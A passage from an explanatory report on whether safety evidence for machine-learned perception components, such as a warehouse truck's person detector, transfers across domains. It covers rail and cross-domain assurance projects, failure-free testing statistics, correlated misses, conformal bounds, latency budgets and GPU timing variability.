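Ariane 501 is much weaker evidence about learned components, because its inertial units had none. Their limit was a fixed number, so an engineer with the trajectory data could have calculated in advance whether the rocket would exceed it. The truck's network also has limits, such as the greatest distance at which it recognises a person, but they are not written in its code and engineers can only estimate them by testing. The inertial units also detected their own error, whereas a network given an unfamiliar image will often return an ordinary-looking answer. The accident shows that an unchanged part can fail in new physical conditions,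 but not how often learned parts do.

It also does not show that a new unit would have been safer, since new software has faults of its own. The Board recommended stating every restriction on a unit's use, checking the code's assumptions about its input values, and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. It did not advise against reuse. An engineer could follow most of these recommendations for the truck's detector, but the list of restrictions would be far longer because it would have to cover lighting, clothing, posture and much else.

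### Road methods on a regional train

The German project safe.trAIn set out to use methods for learned components that had already been tried on cars to build a safety case for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles on open track. According to the trade news site RailTarget, the project was planned for 2022 to 2024, with 17 partners led by Siemens and a budget of about €23 million.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), who worked on the project, describe its approach in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. The development process drew on AMLAS, the method used for SMIRK's safety case, and combined it with the life cycle in EN 50126, a rail standard that does not cover machine learning. The project also based its requirements and tests on the ODD, a concept already well established for cars.

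For its argument pattern, the project compiled a list of 22 "AI safety concerns" from the research literature, such as inaccurate labels on training images. The safety case had to show that each concern was under control. Engineers broke a concern down into goals for this train, turned the goals into verifiable requirements, and chose measurements and remedies for each stage of development. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through inaccurate labels, synthetic data and lack of robustness as examples for the train.

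The list of concerns can be transferred between industries much more easily than the requirements. Zeller and Schnitzer observe that fog and heavy rain matter a great deal for a regional train but are generally no concern for vehicles inside factories. The factory truck's detector could therefore meet a strict robustness requirement without ever having processed an image of fog. Even for a single train, the team needed expert judgement to set thresholds, because it was often unclear how much a given concern affected the safety of the whole system.

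The project identified suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. It dismissed one, that the things the network must recognise might themselves change over the years, on the grounds that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. It could not demonstrate control of the other four:

- **Synthetic data.** Artificial images differ from real ones. The team had a theoretical argument for handling the difference but knew of no publication that had demonstrated it sufficiently.
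- **Corner cases.** Engineers would need a way to find the rare situations within the ODD, and a reliable monitor for situations that the training data did not include.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address how to limit and monitor uncertainty in the network's outputs.
- **Data drift.** Methods exist for noticing that conditions in operation have changed, but nobody had applied them to this train.

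All four affect whether results obtained under one set of conditions will hold under another. Moving a detector to a new machine raises the same problem, so the imported methods were least developed in the areas that would matter most for a transfer.

Other parts of the argument needed new content, including the definition of an obstacle. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) explains that a train has to determine whether an obstacle is on its own track. The design described in Zeller's *safe.trAIn* (2025) therefore has separate components for finding the track and for locating the train on a map. It combines their results with those of several obstacle detectors, some learned and some conventional, which use cameras and lidar (laser ranging).

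The safety goals changed as well. SMIRK is meant to protect pedestrians. Zeller lists two goals for the train. One is to detect people on the track. The other, which a safety argument copied from a car would have left out, is to detect heavy obstacles, such as trees and rocks, that could injure passengers. He links protecting passengers to existing German operating rules, and describes protecting people on the track as probably necessary for public acceptance.

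The targets could not be copied either. The project aimed for a train "overall as good as" a driver and expressed that aim as a 1% target for failure on demand, which is the share of obstacles missed across a set of test scenarios. SMIRK's 7% limit applies to individual images, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Comparing a system with human drivers also requires data on how well drivers perform. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that EU rules allow a simpler approval if a vision system has "similar" functions and interfaces to the driver it replaces. But such a system takes over only some of the driver's mental tasks, and few measurements of the hardest one, obstacle detection, had been published, so the rail sector had to collect its own. The paper provides 711 measurements from controlled experiments,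 which record reaction times and distances to obstacles for different speeds, obstacle sizes, colour contrasts and train protection systems.

Filip (2022), in *Synergies between road and rail transport*, traces many of these differences to the rule that a train may move only after receiving a "movement authority", which reserves a path for it, whereas a car may proceed unless something forbids it. Existing train protection systems enforce this rule at SIL 4. Filip therefore suggests adding learned functions, such as obstacle detection, on top of these systems without replacing them.

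In one respect, a learned component's errors matter less in rail, because other equipment already keeps trains apart. However, that equipment does not account for a person who climbs onto the line, so the detector on a driverless train may have no backup for that hazard, while a car with automatic braking usually still has a driver.

PROWL, a monitor from safe.trAIn, looks easier to reuse than safe.trAIn's targets. It flags objects that the ODD does not include, using a large general-purpose vision model to compare parts of an image with a bank of examples for each expected object. In Zeller's examples, it correctly flagged a shopping cart and a signal box. The truck's maker might be able to use the same software with examples of racks and pallets, but would need to measure its error rate again in the warehouse.

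The project's results have not yet led to an approved train. According to DIN, the project developed the driverless system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. VDE, Germany's electrical engineering association, says the work led to two specifications, one on terminology and one on the ODD. Siemens Mobility and its partners have since demonstrated automated driving with a real train in another project, AutomatedTrain. According to Global Railway Review, the approval processes are still to come. It also reports that the technology is feasible on open track, but its source for this is a Siemens Mobility executive.

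### Shared terms for road, air and sea

Shipping and aviation have also taken up the operational design domain (ODD). The British Standards Institution published a taxonomy of operating conditions for automated cars in 2020 and an aviation version based on it in 2024. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, gives this history in a 2024 progress report on its cross-domain work and describes adoption in shipping as widespread. WMG isn't neutral, since it has promoted the idea in all three industries.

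The ODD concept did not fit shipping completely. Its advocates accepted that ships also needed an "operational envelope", and WMG planned to agree how the two concepts relate and start work on a maritime taxonomy the following year. WMG doesn't explain why ships needed the envelope. A plausible reason is that an ODD lists conditions but doesn't cover what the system can do in them or who is in charge, and control of a ship may be shared between automation, a crew and operators on shore.

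WMG reports that people drafting rules for automated driving are learning from aviation's safety management and its ways of qualifying simulators. The transfer needs some care because aviation has used simulators mainly to train pilots, and much less to show that an automated system is safe. A simulator can convince a pilot without producing the data that a real camera would. To check for this, WMG proposes sending a vehicle along the same route in the real and virtual worlds and comparing the raw sensor outputs.

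The progress report follows up a larger exercise from 2022 and 2023. In WMG, University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, the organisers describe over 200 person-days of discussion in 10 working-party meetings, with participants from more than 30 organisations. Regulators made up most of the early meetings, and developers and potential users joined later. The participants sorted the elements of assurance into those that land, air and sea transport share and those that remain specific. This is a condensed version of their table:

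| Subject | Shared by land, air and sea | Specific to each |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The ODD concept and a method for defining one | Detailed terms, and how road users, aircraft or vessels interact |
| Rules of behaviour | A process for turning existing rules into a form machines can use | The rules of the road, air and sea themselves |
| Acceptable risk | A method for defining "safe enough" | The safety thresholds |
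| Simulation | A process for qualifying a simulator | How closely it must match reality, and sometimes the weather model |
| Remote operation | Guiding principles | Detailed standards |
| Management and oversight | Safety management, independent assessment, staff qualifications, security | Controls for particular risks |
| People in charge | The concept behind levels of automation | What the user must do, and so what training is needed |

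In almost every row, the shared column contains a method and the specific column contains its results. The participants agreed, for example, that all three sectors could use the same method to decide what is safe enough and still arrive at different thresholds.

The table records informed opinion. Nobody took one method through approval in all three sectors to see where it failed. Some of the agreement also means little, because almost any method seems universal if described generally enough. "Define the operating conditions" applies to both a ferry and a drone, but it gives the ferry's engineer little help with fog, tides or fishing boats.

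WMG's report also suggests that a developer write a system safety case, which argues that the system is safe within its ODD, and a separate operational safety case for each place of use. The system safety case would stay the same until somebody modified the system. The truck's maker could then keep most of its argument when selling the truck to a second warehouse, and would add a comparison between that building and the ODD. The car, the train and the other machines would each need a new system safety case, because the package would be part of a different system.

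### What six regulators agreed on

The Warwick meetings concerned transport, but a workshop at the University of Manchester on 2 September 2024 brought together six UK regulatory and assurance bodies responsible for workplace safety, nuclear power, rail standards, shipping, the environment and civil aviation. They considered robots that inspect railways, radioactive rooms and underwater pier supports, and a drone that looks for fires and puts them out.

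Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report that participants broadly agreed on the types of evidence an assurance case should include. Participants wanted a mixture of simulation, physical tests and trials in real conditions, along with hazard analysis, compliance with the relevant standards and proof that a human operator could intervene effectively. Their sector-specific concerns included collision avoidance for ground robots, cybersecurity for drones and battery degradation for nuclear robots.

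All of the robots need an assurance case that states its assumptions about the environment. A developer could reuse that heading for all of them, but very little of the text beneath it, because the assumptions differ. For the nuclear robot, they included stable radiation levels in the room after it had entered. The rail robot works outdoors, where it may meet trespassers, and the underwater robots face different conditions near the shore and further out.

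Participants said it was hard to ensure that off-the-shelf components met safety standards because operating environments vary so much. They also reported problems when people repurpose robots for tasks beyond the robots' original safety limits. The truck's maker proposes to do something similar with its detector.

The workshop's hosts plan to develop reusable assurance patterns and a "reference assurance case" that developers could adapt for each project. They expect these to save time, improve quality and make approval easier, but the workshop did not test this. The published account also keeps the regulators' answers anonymous, so a developer cannot tell which regulator would accept which evidence, and two regulators that both ask for simulation may disagree about how much is enough.

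### The case for transfer

NVIDIA, which supplies computing hardware and software to makers of both cars and robots, has made the most ambitious claim for transfer. In 2026, it said that its vehicle safety processes and tools carry over to robots. This is weaker evidence than an independent assessor's finding would be, because NVIDIA is describing products that it wants to sell in both markets.

The claim is still believable, partly because it covers only processes and tools, two of the five kinds of transfer. Both industries have to manage requirements, check software and record changes, so a company that has learned to do this well for cars shouldn't have to learn it again for robots. A tool that finds programming errors in a car's code can also find them in a robot's.

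Processes and tools alone wouldn't make the walking robot safe, because it cannot rely on an emergency stop as a car can. A robot maker who accepted NVIDIA's claim in full would still need to identify new hazards, set new thresholds and produce new test results. The claim would have stronger support if an independent assessor approved a robot partly on the basis of records from a vehicle and published which records counted and which did not.

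### Which kinds of transfer have worked

In the cases so far, processes and argument patterns transferred better than thresholds and evidence. Processes are not specific to a particular machine, whereas a threshold such as a permitted miss rate depends on speed, distance, whether a backup is available, and someone's judgement about tolerable risk, any of which may change in the new domain. Tools fall in between, since engineers can move a simulator or a monitor but then have to check it against local conditions.

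However, the comparison is a little unfair to components, because people tend to call a process transfer successful once another industry adopts the process, whereas a component has to work. Ariane 5's inertial units failed within 40 seconds of lift-off. The road methods in safe.trAIn have not been tested in operation, because the project ended with an example safety case for a train that existed only in concept and simulation. None of these cases shows that systems developed with a borrowed process have fewer accidents.

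None of the cases here also involves putting a network trained in one domain into service in another, as the truck's maker wants to do. They cover only the transfer of conventional software components and of methods related to learning.

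## Why does evidence of safety stop holding when a system is moved?

Evidence of safety applies to a system under particular conditions, and moving the system changes those conditions. For simple kinds of evidence, engineers can calculate how much the change matters.

### What failure-free testing supports

If a system's true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than about 3/n. This is why the truck's trial needed about 3,000 approaches.

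Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but advises first asking how thoroughly anyone looked for adverse effects. Likewise, a truck log with no recorded misses means little if nobody checked for people the truck passed without reacting.

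Under this rule, a target of one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours, which would take 10,000 trucks running 20 hours a day about 41 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a target for driverless cars of one fatal event in 10 billion miles. By the same rule, that requires 30 billion miles without a fatal event. The paper concludes that assessors must combine operational testing with evidence from design and verification.

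Targets for less severe events are easier to test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses an example from the car standard ISO 21448, in which an automatic emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers caused one such collision every million kilometres (an invented figure), a test fleet would have to cover 3 million kilometres without once braking without cause. Because engineers take the human rate from traffic statistics, the target depends on the country as well as the vehicle, and the warehouse truck would need a different benchmark.

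Betschinske and colleagues, whose research the car supplier Continental funded, also reviewed ways to shorten road testing. Every method had gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. One popular alternative is to test mainly high-risk scenarios. Simple models in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) suggest that neither this approach nor driving more miles is always better than the other.

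A maker may prefer to rely on a product's service history. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that IEC 61508 would require 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for SIL 1. This is the rule of three again, since 3/300,000 is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the weakest rate that SIL 1 allows. The paper also cites the rail standard EN 50129, which recommends one million hours for SIL 3 and 4. By itself, a million hours supports only 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still SIL 1, so most of the evidence for the higher levels would have to come from the safety analysis and documentation that the standard also recommends.

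Schäbe and Braband accept a service history as evidence of safety only if the old and new environments are similar and the component is unchanged. Even a bug fix usually makes it a different component. Users must also have recorded every failure and all the hours of use.

Evidence of safety from one setting applies to another only if the settings are similar, and that includes the people involved. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. The fault had been there from the start, so some of the machine's early good record may have been due to operators typing too slowly to trigger it.

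### The mix of conditions

A measured error rate is an average over the conditions in the trial. Suppose the truck's detector misses 1% of people by day and 10% at dusk. In a warehouse where 95% of encounters happen by day and the rest at dusk, it misses 1.45% overall (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%). In a second warehouse, where half of encounters happen at dusk, it misses 5.5%. Another detector that missed 3% of people at any hour would be worse for the first warehouse but better for the second.

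The mix also affects the bound given by the rule of three. If the detector made no mistakes in 3,000 approaches at the first warehouse, the overall bound there is 0.1%. But only about 150 of those approaches were at dusk, so the bound for dusk is 3/150, or 2%. At the second warehouse, the same clean record supports an overall bound of only about 1%.

Both warehouses could have the same operational design domain (ODD), because an ODD typically lists which conditions occur but not how often they occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) presents a method for deriving an ODD automatically from recordings. The method counts how often each condition occurred, but the count does not affect the ODD's boundary. The paper also defines two ODDs as similar if both lead to the same set of outputs, however often each output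 occurs, and leaves comparing frequencies to future work. The two warehouses' ODDs would probably be similar under this definition, even though the detector's miss rate is nearly four times higher in the second warehouse.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that process text. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability changed substantially with the assumed mix of the two. The mixes were hypothetical because nobody had measured what real users ask.

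The truck's maker could publish a miss rate for each condition and let buyers weight the rates by their own mix of conditions. This is much better than a single figure, but it works only if "dusk" means the same thing in both buildings. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) defines conditions far more narrowly. One of its "operational slices" is a dry urban road by day, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, running one software version. Engineers can reuse the result from a narrower slice more confidently, but that slice contains fewer trials. A car travelling at 20 metres per second falls outside every slice that the truck's maker has tested.

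Failure records also need to include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that can overrule a driving system's plan. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by not stepping in when it should. If the log only counts failures, an assessor might try to compensate with cautious assumptions, but the resulting claim can still be dangerously optimistic. The type of failure also matters when the system is moved to another domain, because a needless stop can do more harm on a train than in the warehouse.

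Engineers may not be able to tell which type of failure occurred, even from a detailed log. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in simulation, and the result depends on their model.

### Misses that come together

Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of images, and the truck fails to brake only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the detector either detects the person in all five images or misses them in all five, the probability is one in a hundred, even though the measured miss rate is still 1%.

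The truth will be somewhere in between, but images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If the network misses someone crouching behind a pallet, it will probably miss them in the next image too.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review why failures cluster. Software has "failure regions", sets of inputs that make it fail, and because a machine's surroundings change gradually, its inputs may stay in such a region for some time. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make a second more likely. Conditions may also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into worsening turbulence.

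How much misses cluster can change with the machine. A walking robot's view sways with each step, for example, so its misses might be less closely linked than those of a truck waiting in an aisle. An engineer would have to measure this on the robot.

Clustering also makes a test provide less evidence than it seems to. If 3,000 clean images come from 100 approaches, the number of independent trials may be closer to 100, which would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 3%.

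Salako and Zhao show how assessors can include their doubts about whether trials are independent in the calculation. They find that assuming independence can make a claim too optimistic, though in some situations it does little harm. They also find that a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. This is probably because isolated failures among many successes suggest that the trials were independent, whereas a clean record might come from one long, easy stretch.

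Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, may also help when a system moves. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets a certain target. The calculation finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Salako and Zhao cite 2020 work by Littlewood and colleagues that applied this method to a system in a new environment, given evidence that the system was "no worse" there than in the old one. The truck's maker might be able to defend a claim of "no worse" for a second warehouse with better lighting, but would struggle to do so for a car, which has to detect people more than ten times as far away.

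### From a model's error rate to a system's risk

An error rate per image doesn't indicate how often the machine will do something dangerous. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* connects the two for a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The steps are:

1. **Set the target.** The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in 4 flights out of 10,000. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each taxi operation is half that, or 2 in 10,000.
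2. **Find the time available.** The system must work at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) and detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the aircraft brakes at 6 metres per second every second. Reacting uses 46 metres and braking uses 20, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. The camera supplies 12 images in that time.
3. **Choose a rule for combining images.** The software confirms a sign if the network reports it in at least 6 of the 12, so 7 misses mean failure.
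4. **Work back to the network.** If the images are independent, a miss rate of 12.4% per image would just meet the target. The paper chooses 10%, which gives 7 or more misses about 5 times in 100,000.

The same network would be inadequate on a slightly faster aircraft. At 35 knots, reacting takes 54 metres and braking takes 27, which leaves 4 metres and time for only two images. Even if one detection were enough to confirm a sign, the network would miss the sign in both images once in every 100 operations (0.1 × 0.1), which is 50 times the permitted rate.

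The target might also change. The assessment rates the loss of this warning as minor because pilots are still expected to look for signs themselves. If the aircraft had no pilot, the assessors would probably set a much stricter target.

The paper acknowledges that successive images are not independent. It assumes independence only to set the requirements, which it says engineers must verify with realistic image sequences. If the network either detected a sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, a 10% miss rate would mean failure in one taxi operation in ten, which is 500 times the target.

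Speed had a similar effect in a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) kept the detector's error rates fixed and varied the car's initial speed. In one set of results, the chance of meeting the safety specification fell as initial speed rose. A slower car makes more observations before it reaches the crossing, so the detector has to make several mistakes in a row for the car to keep gaining speed.

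Borg and colleagues found that false detections by SMIRK's network do not always cause ghost braking, and concluded that testing on single images is not enough. A maker who reuses the network with different radar or braking logic has to repeat the tests on the whole system.

### Error bounds calibrated on past data

Conformal prediction bounds a model's errors without requiring knowledge of how the model works. Suppose the truck's engineers want to bound how far the network misjudges a person's distance. They record 99 approaches that they did not use for training, measure the error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 30 centimetres, the method guarantees at least a 95% chance that the error on the next approach will be no more than 30 centimetres, so the truck can brake as if each person were that much closer.

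If the new approach comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked, so the chance that it lands in the last five is 5%.

Conformal methods assume no distribution shift. Li and colleagues warn that when this assumption fails, engineers can no longer trust the confidence that these methods provide.

A change in the mix of conditions is enough to cause this. In the worst case for the first warehouse, the bound holds for every approach by day and fails for every approach at dusk. It then holds for 95% of approaches, as guaranteed. In the second warehouse, where half the approaches happen at dusk, it would hold for only 50%.

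Christensen and colleagues use a conformal method to set the boundary of their data-derived ODD, with a chosen limit on how often the boundary excludes valid conditions. That limit depends on the same assumption, so it too may need recalibrating after a move.

Recalibration takes fairly little work. The engineers could record 99 approaches in the second warehouse and calculate a new bound for it. They could do the same on a car, but this would only measure the network's errors, not reduce them. If the network misjudged distances on the road by up to 15 metres, the new bound would be valid but probably useless for braking.

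### Which assumptions researchers state

Guarantees depend heavily on assumptions, so it would help if researchers stated them. Li and colleagues examined how well researchers do this in 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems while they run. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by subject. An item could have several labels, so the percentages below are shares of the 637 labels on assumptions.

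| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The stopping-distance equation describes the truck accurately |
| External constraints | 19.0% | People in the aisles walk and do not run |
| Physical matters, including timing | 18.7% | The brakes bite within half a second |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The detector's miss rate stays below a stated limit |

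Assumptions about sensing and perception were rare, even though many of these systems depend on a camera or other sensor. These assumptions supported safety guarantees less often than guarantees about performance or feasibility (whether a valid plan exists at all). Researchers also seldom stated properties of the neural networks. They usually treated a network as part of a general mathematical model, which makes it hard to tell which of the network's properties a guarantee needs.

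Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states. A proof about the truck might assume that nobody is within 3 metres when it begins to move. The proof would be sound, but it would not cover a busier warehouse where people often stand closer. Li and colleagues ask researchers to state such limits and show how their results change as sensing gets worse.

One paper in the survey states a precise sensing assumption. Its safety guarantee holds only if no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any consecutive series of a given length. For the truck, this might be "at most one missed detection in any five consecutive images". Unlike an average miss rate, this limits how closely misses can cluster. Engineers can check it on a new machine by comparing logged detections with a reliable record of where people were.

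Timing is rarer still, with less than 6% of the labels on assumptions and 2% of the 496 labels on guarantees, compared with 27% for safety. These figures understate the attention timing receives, because the survey excluded research on real-time scheduling, where much of the work on deadlines appears. Some papers also include timing within a larger model, which the survey may have labelled as modelling. Published papers have limited space, so an assumption missing from one may still appear in the engineering records of a real product.

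## What must an assurance argument say about time?

Accuracy tests reveal very little about timing. In an experiment in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), an image network took 14.5 milliseconds per image. When other programs kept the same processor 75% busy, it took 73.7 milliseconds, but its accuracy changed by less than 1%.

An assurance argument therefore needs separate claims about time, which were rare in the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed.

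### From the camera to the brake

Engineers describe timing with several terms that are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The latest time at which a task may deliver its result | The network must finish with one image within 100 ms, before its next run |
| Worst-case execution time | The longest a program can take on a particular processor, whatever its input | The longest the network can take over any image |
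| Jitter | Variation in timing from one run to the next | 60 ms for one image, 90 ms for the next |
| Data age | The time between taking a measurement and using it | How old the image is when the braking module acts on it |
| Clock error | The difference between two clocks that ought to agree | The braking computer's clock is 40 ms behind the camera's |
| End-to-end latency | The time from the first stage of the loop to the last | From the image to the moment the brakes bite, which is τ in the stopping-distance formula |

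Clock error matters because software calculates data age by subtracting the camera's time stamp from its own clock. With the 40 ms error in the table, an image that is 300 ms old appears to be only 260 ms old.

The truck's safety case allows half a second of end-to-end latency. A latency budget divides that time among the stages. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Stage | Usual time (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
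|---|---|---|
| Camera exposes and transfers the image | 30 | 40 |
| Image waits for the network's next run | 50 | 100 |
| Network looks for people | 60 | 90 |
| Braking module decides | 20 | 40 |
| Command travels to the brakes | 10 | 20 |
| Brakes build up force | 130 | 190 |
| Total | 300 | 480 |

The brakes usually engage after 0.3 seconds, but the safety case has to use the longest times, which leave only 20 ms to spare. If another program slowed one run of the network to 610 ms, the total would reach one second, and the images queued behind it would be processed even later. The budget must also cover anything the maker adds to the loop, such as the time a run-time supervisor needs to switch controllers. An AI agent that took several seconds to choose an action would exceed the budget many times over.

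*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that driving software schedules small pieces of code, whereas a safety limit usually applies to a whole chain of them. The brakes can therefore be applied late even when every piece meets its own deadline.

Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026), in *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, measured part of such a chain on a production driving computer. The time from the camera's shutter to the planner's output averaged 296 ms, within a budget of 350 ms. The computer starts a new cycle every 100 ms, so each plan describes a scene about three cycles old. A buyer who knew only that the computer produced ten plans a second might not realise this.

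An assessor could not use 296 ms as the car's τ because it is an average with no proven upper limit, and it leaves out the motion controller and the brakes. Saito and colleagues also don't explain where the 350 ms comes from, and treat that as a separate question.

The design makes data age easy to check because every result carries the exposure time of the original image through the whole chain. In an earlier version, the software replaced that time with the time it merged data from different sensors, so a plan based on an old image could look fresh.

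### What a delay costs each machine

The formula d = vτ + v²/(2a) shows how much the same delay affects different machines. The car below is slower than the one in the earlier example, and the train is faster.

| Machine | Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance at 0.3 s latency | Distance at 1 s latency | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2 | 2 | 1.6 m | 3.0 m | 88% |
| Car | 15 | 6 | 23.25 m | 33.75 m | 45% |
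| Train | 40 | 0.8 | 1,012 m | 1,040 m | 3% |

Dividing the distance covered during the delay by the braking distance gives 2aτ/v. A delay therefore matters when it is long compared with v/a, the time the machine takes to brake to a stop. That time is 1 second for the truck, 2.5 seconds for the car and 50 seconds for the train.

The train's main difficulty is seeing far enough, and a faster computer would not help. It needs to detect a person more than a kilometre away, which neither the truck nor the car had to do. A person who is 600 pixels tall in the truck's camera at 3 metres would be less than 2 pixels tall in the same camera at 1,012 metres.

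Even the train's 3% can be dangerous. Suppose each machine detects a person at exactly the distance it needs to stop with 0.3 seconds of latency, but takes a full second to react. The truck reaches the person before its brakes take effect and hits them at its full 2 m/s. The car hits them at about 11 m/s and the train at nearly 7 m/s, which could easily be fatal.

A maker can sometimes compensate for a delay by limiting speed. With one second of latency, the truck needs 3 metres to stop from 2 m/s but only 2 metres from about 1.46 m/s. The lower speed limit would restore the metre of margin in the truck's safety case, and the argument would then depend on the truck keeping to that limit.

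The drone and the walking robot need different calculations. The drone still covers a distance vτ before it starts to turn or climb, but the rest of the calculation depends on how sharply it can manoeuvre. The robot has a second control loop that keeps it upright, and that loop has its own limit on delay.

### Time limits for faults

Stopping distance calculations assume that the vehicle has no faults. To account for faults, the car industry uses the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), ISO 26262 defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle must detect the fault and react within that time. An engineering blog post, *FTTI* (2024), adds that the definition assumes no safety mechanism activates, and gives 500 ms as an example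 for unintended acceleration.

Industrial plants have a similar limit, called the process safety time. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* describes the rule in IEC 61508:

time between diagnostic tests + time to reach or maintain a safe state < process safety time

Suppose the truck's camera freezes and keeps sending the same empty picture, just as a person comes within 3 metres. At 2 m/s, the truck would hit the person in 1.5 seconds, but it needs 1 metre to brake, so the collision becomes unavoidable after 1 second. If the software checks for a frozen picture every 0.5 seconds and the brakes engage 0.25 seconds after a failed check, the truck stops in time.

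The limit could be 1 second or 1.5 depending on what counts as the hazardous event, so two suppliers could quote different limits for the same brakes. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that car makers can record precisely when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) found that ISO 26262 gives very little guidance on how to divide the interval.

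The car's interval starts with a fault in the car's own electronics, whereas the process safety time can also start with a failure in the plant itself, such as a jammed valve. The process safety time also depends on how quickly pressure or temperature then rises, which may take minutes.

Cars and industrial systems also differ in how often they can test for hidden faults at start-up. A car can test itself every time it starts, but Analog Devices notes that an industrial safety system may run for 20 or 30 years without a restart. A camera check that runs only at start-up might therefore be adequate in a car but useless in a plant.

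Neither limit covers a truck with no faults that reacts too slowly when somebody steps out; the latency budget addresses that case. The limits also fit poorly when a network fails to recognise a person, because that weakness has existed since training and the interval has no obvious starting point.

### Why a network's running time is hard to bound

For a simple program on a simple processor, engineers can find the longest path through the code, count the processor cycles it needs and divide by the clock speed. The result is a worst-case execution time for all inputs, including untested ones.

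This rarely works for neural networks, which usually run on a graphics processor (GPU) under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) explains that designers optimise this hardware and software for average speed. Programs also compete for shared caches, data buses and memory, especially when several networks use one processor. Yet for safety, predictable worst-case timing can matter more than average efficiency (Zhu, Huang et al., *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*).

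Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, measured the effect by running a standard image network 100,000 times on the same input. Because the input never changed, any variation came from the platform. They divided the slowest run by the median:

- On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task, the ratio was 1.5.
- On a Jetson Orin, NVIDIA's small computer for robots and vehicles, it reached 4.4.
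- On an NVIDIA L4, a data-centre GPU, it reached 23.6 in the worst case.

Que and colleagues built their own system on the FPGA, and these are the worst results for each platform. Another GPU had a ratio of only 1.07 when idle, but 2.13 when it shared its time with another program. The stronger finding is that the Orin's slowest run kept getting slower the longer they measured, so a short test would have made the Orin look more predictable than it was.

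A measured maximum may be lower than the true worst-case execution time. By the rule of three, 100,000 independent runs support only the claim that at most about 3 runs in 100,000 will take longer than the slowest so far. At ten images a second, that would allow one slower run about every 55 minutes.

Some networks also do more work for some images than for others. Que and colleagues tested a driving network that adapts its work to the scene, and its slowest run took 2.75 times the median, compared with 1.11 times for a network that does a fixed amount of work. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* attributes much of the variation in running time to the number of objects and the complexity of the scene. But the adaptive network's running time had almost no correlation with the number of objects. Both findings may hold, because the running time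 of later stages, such as tracking each pedestrian, can depend on the number of objects even if the network's does not. Still, a test that only filled the scene with people might miss the network's slowest images.

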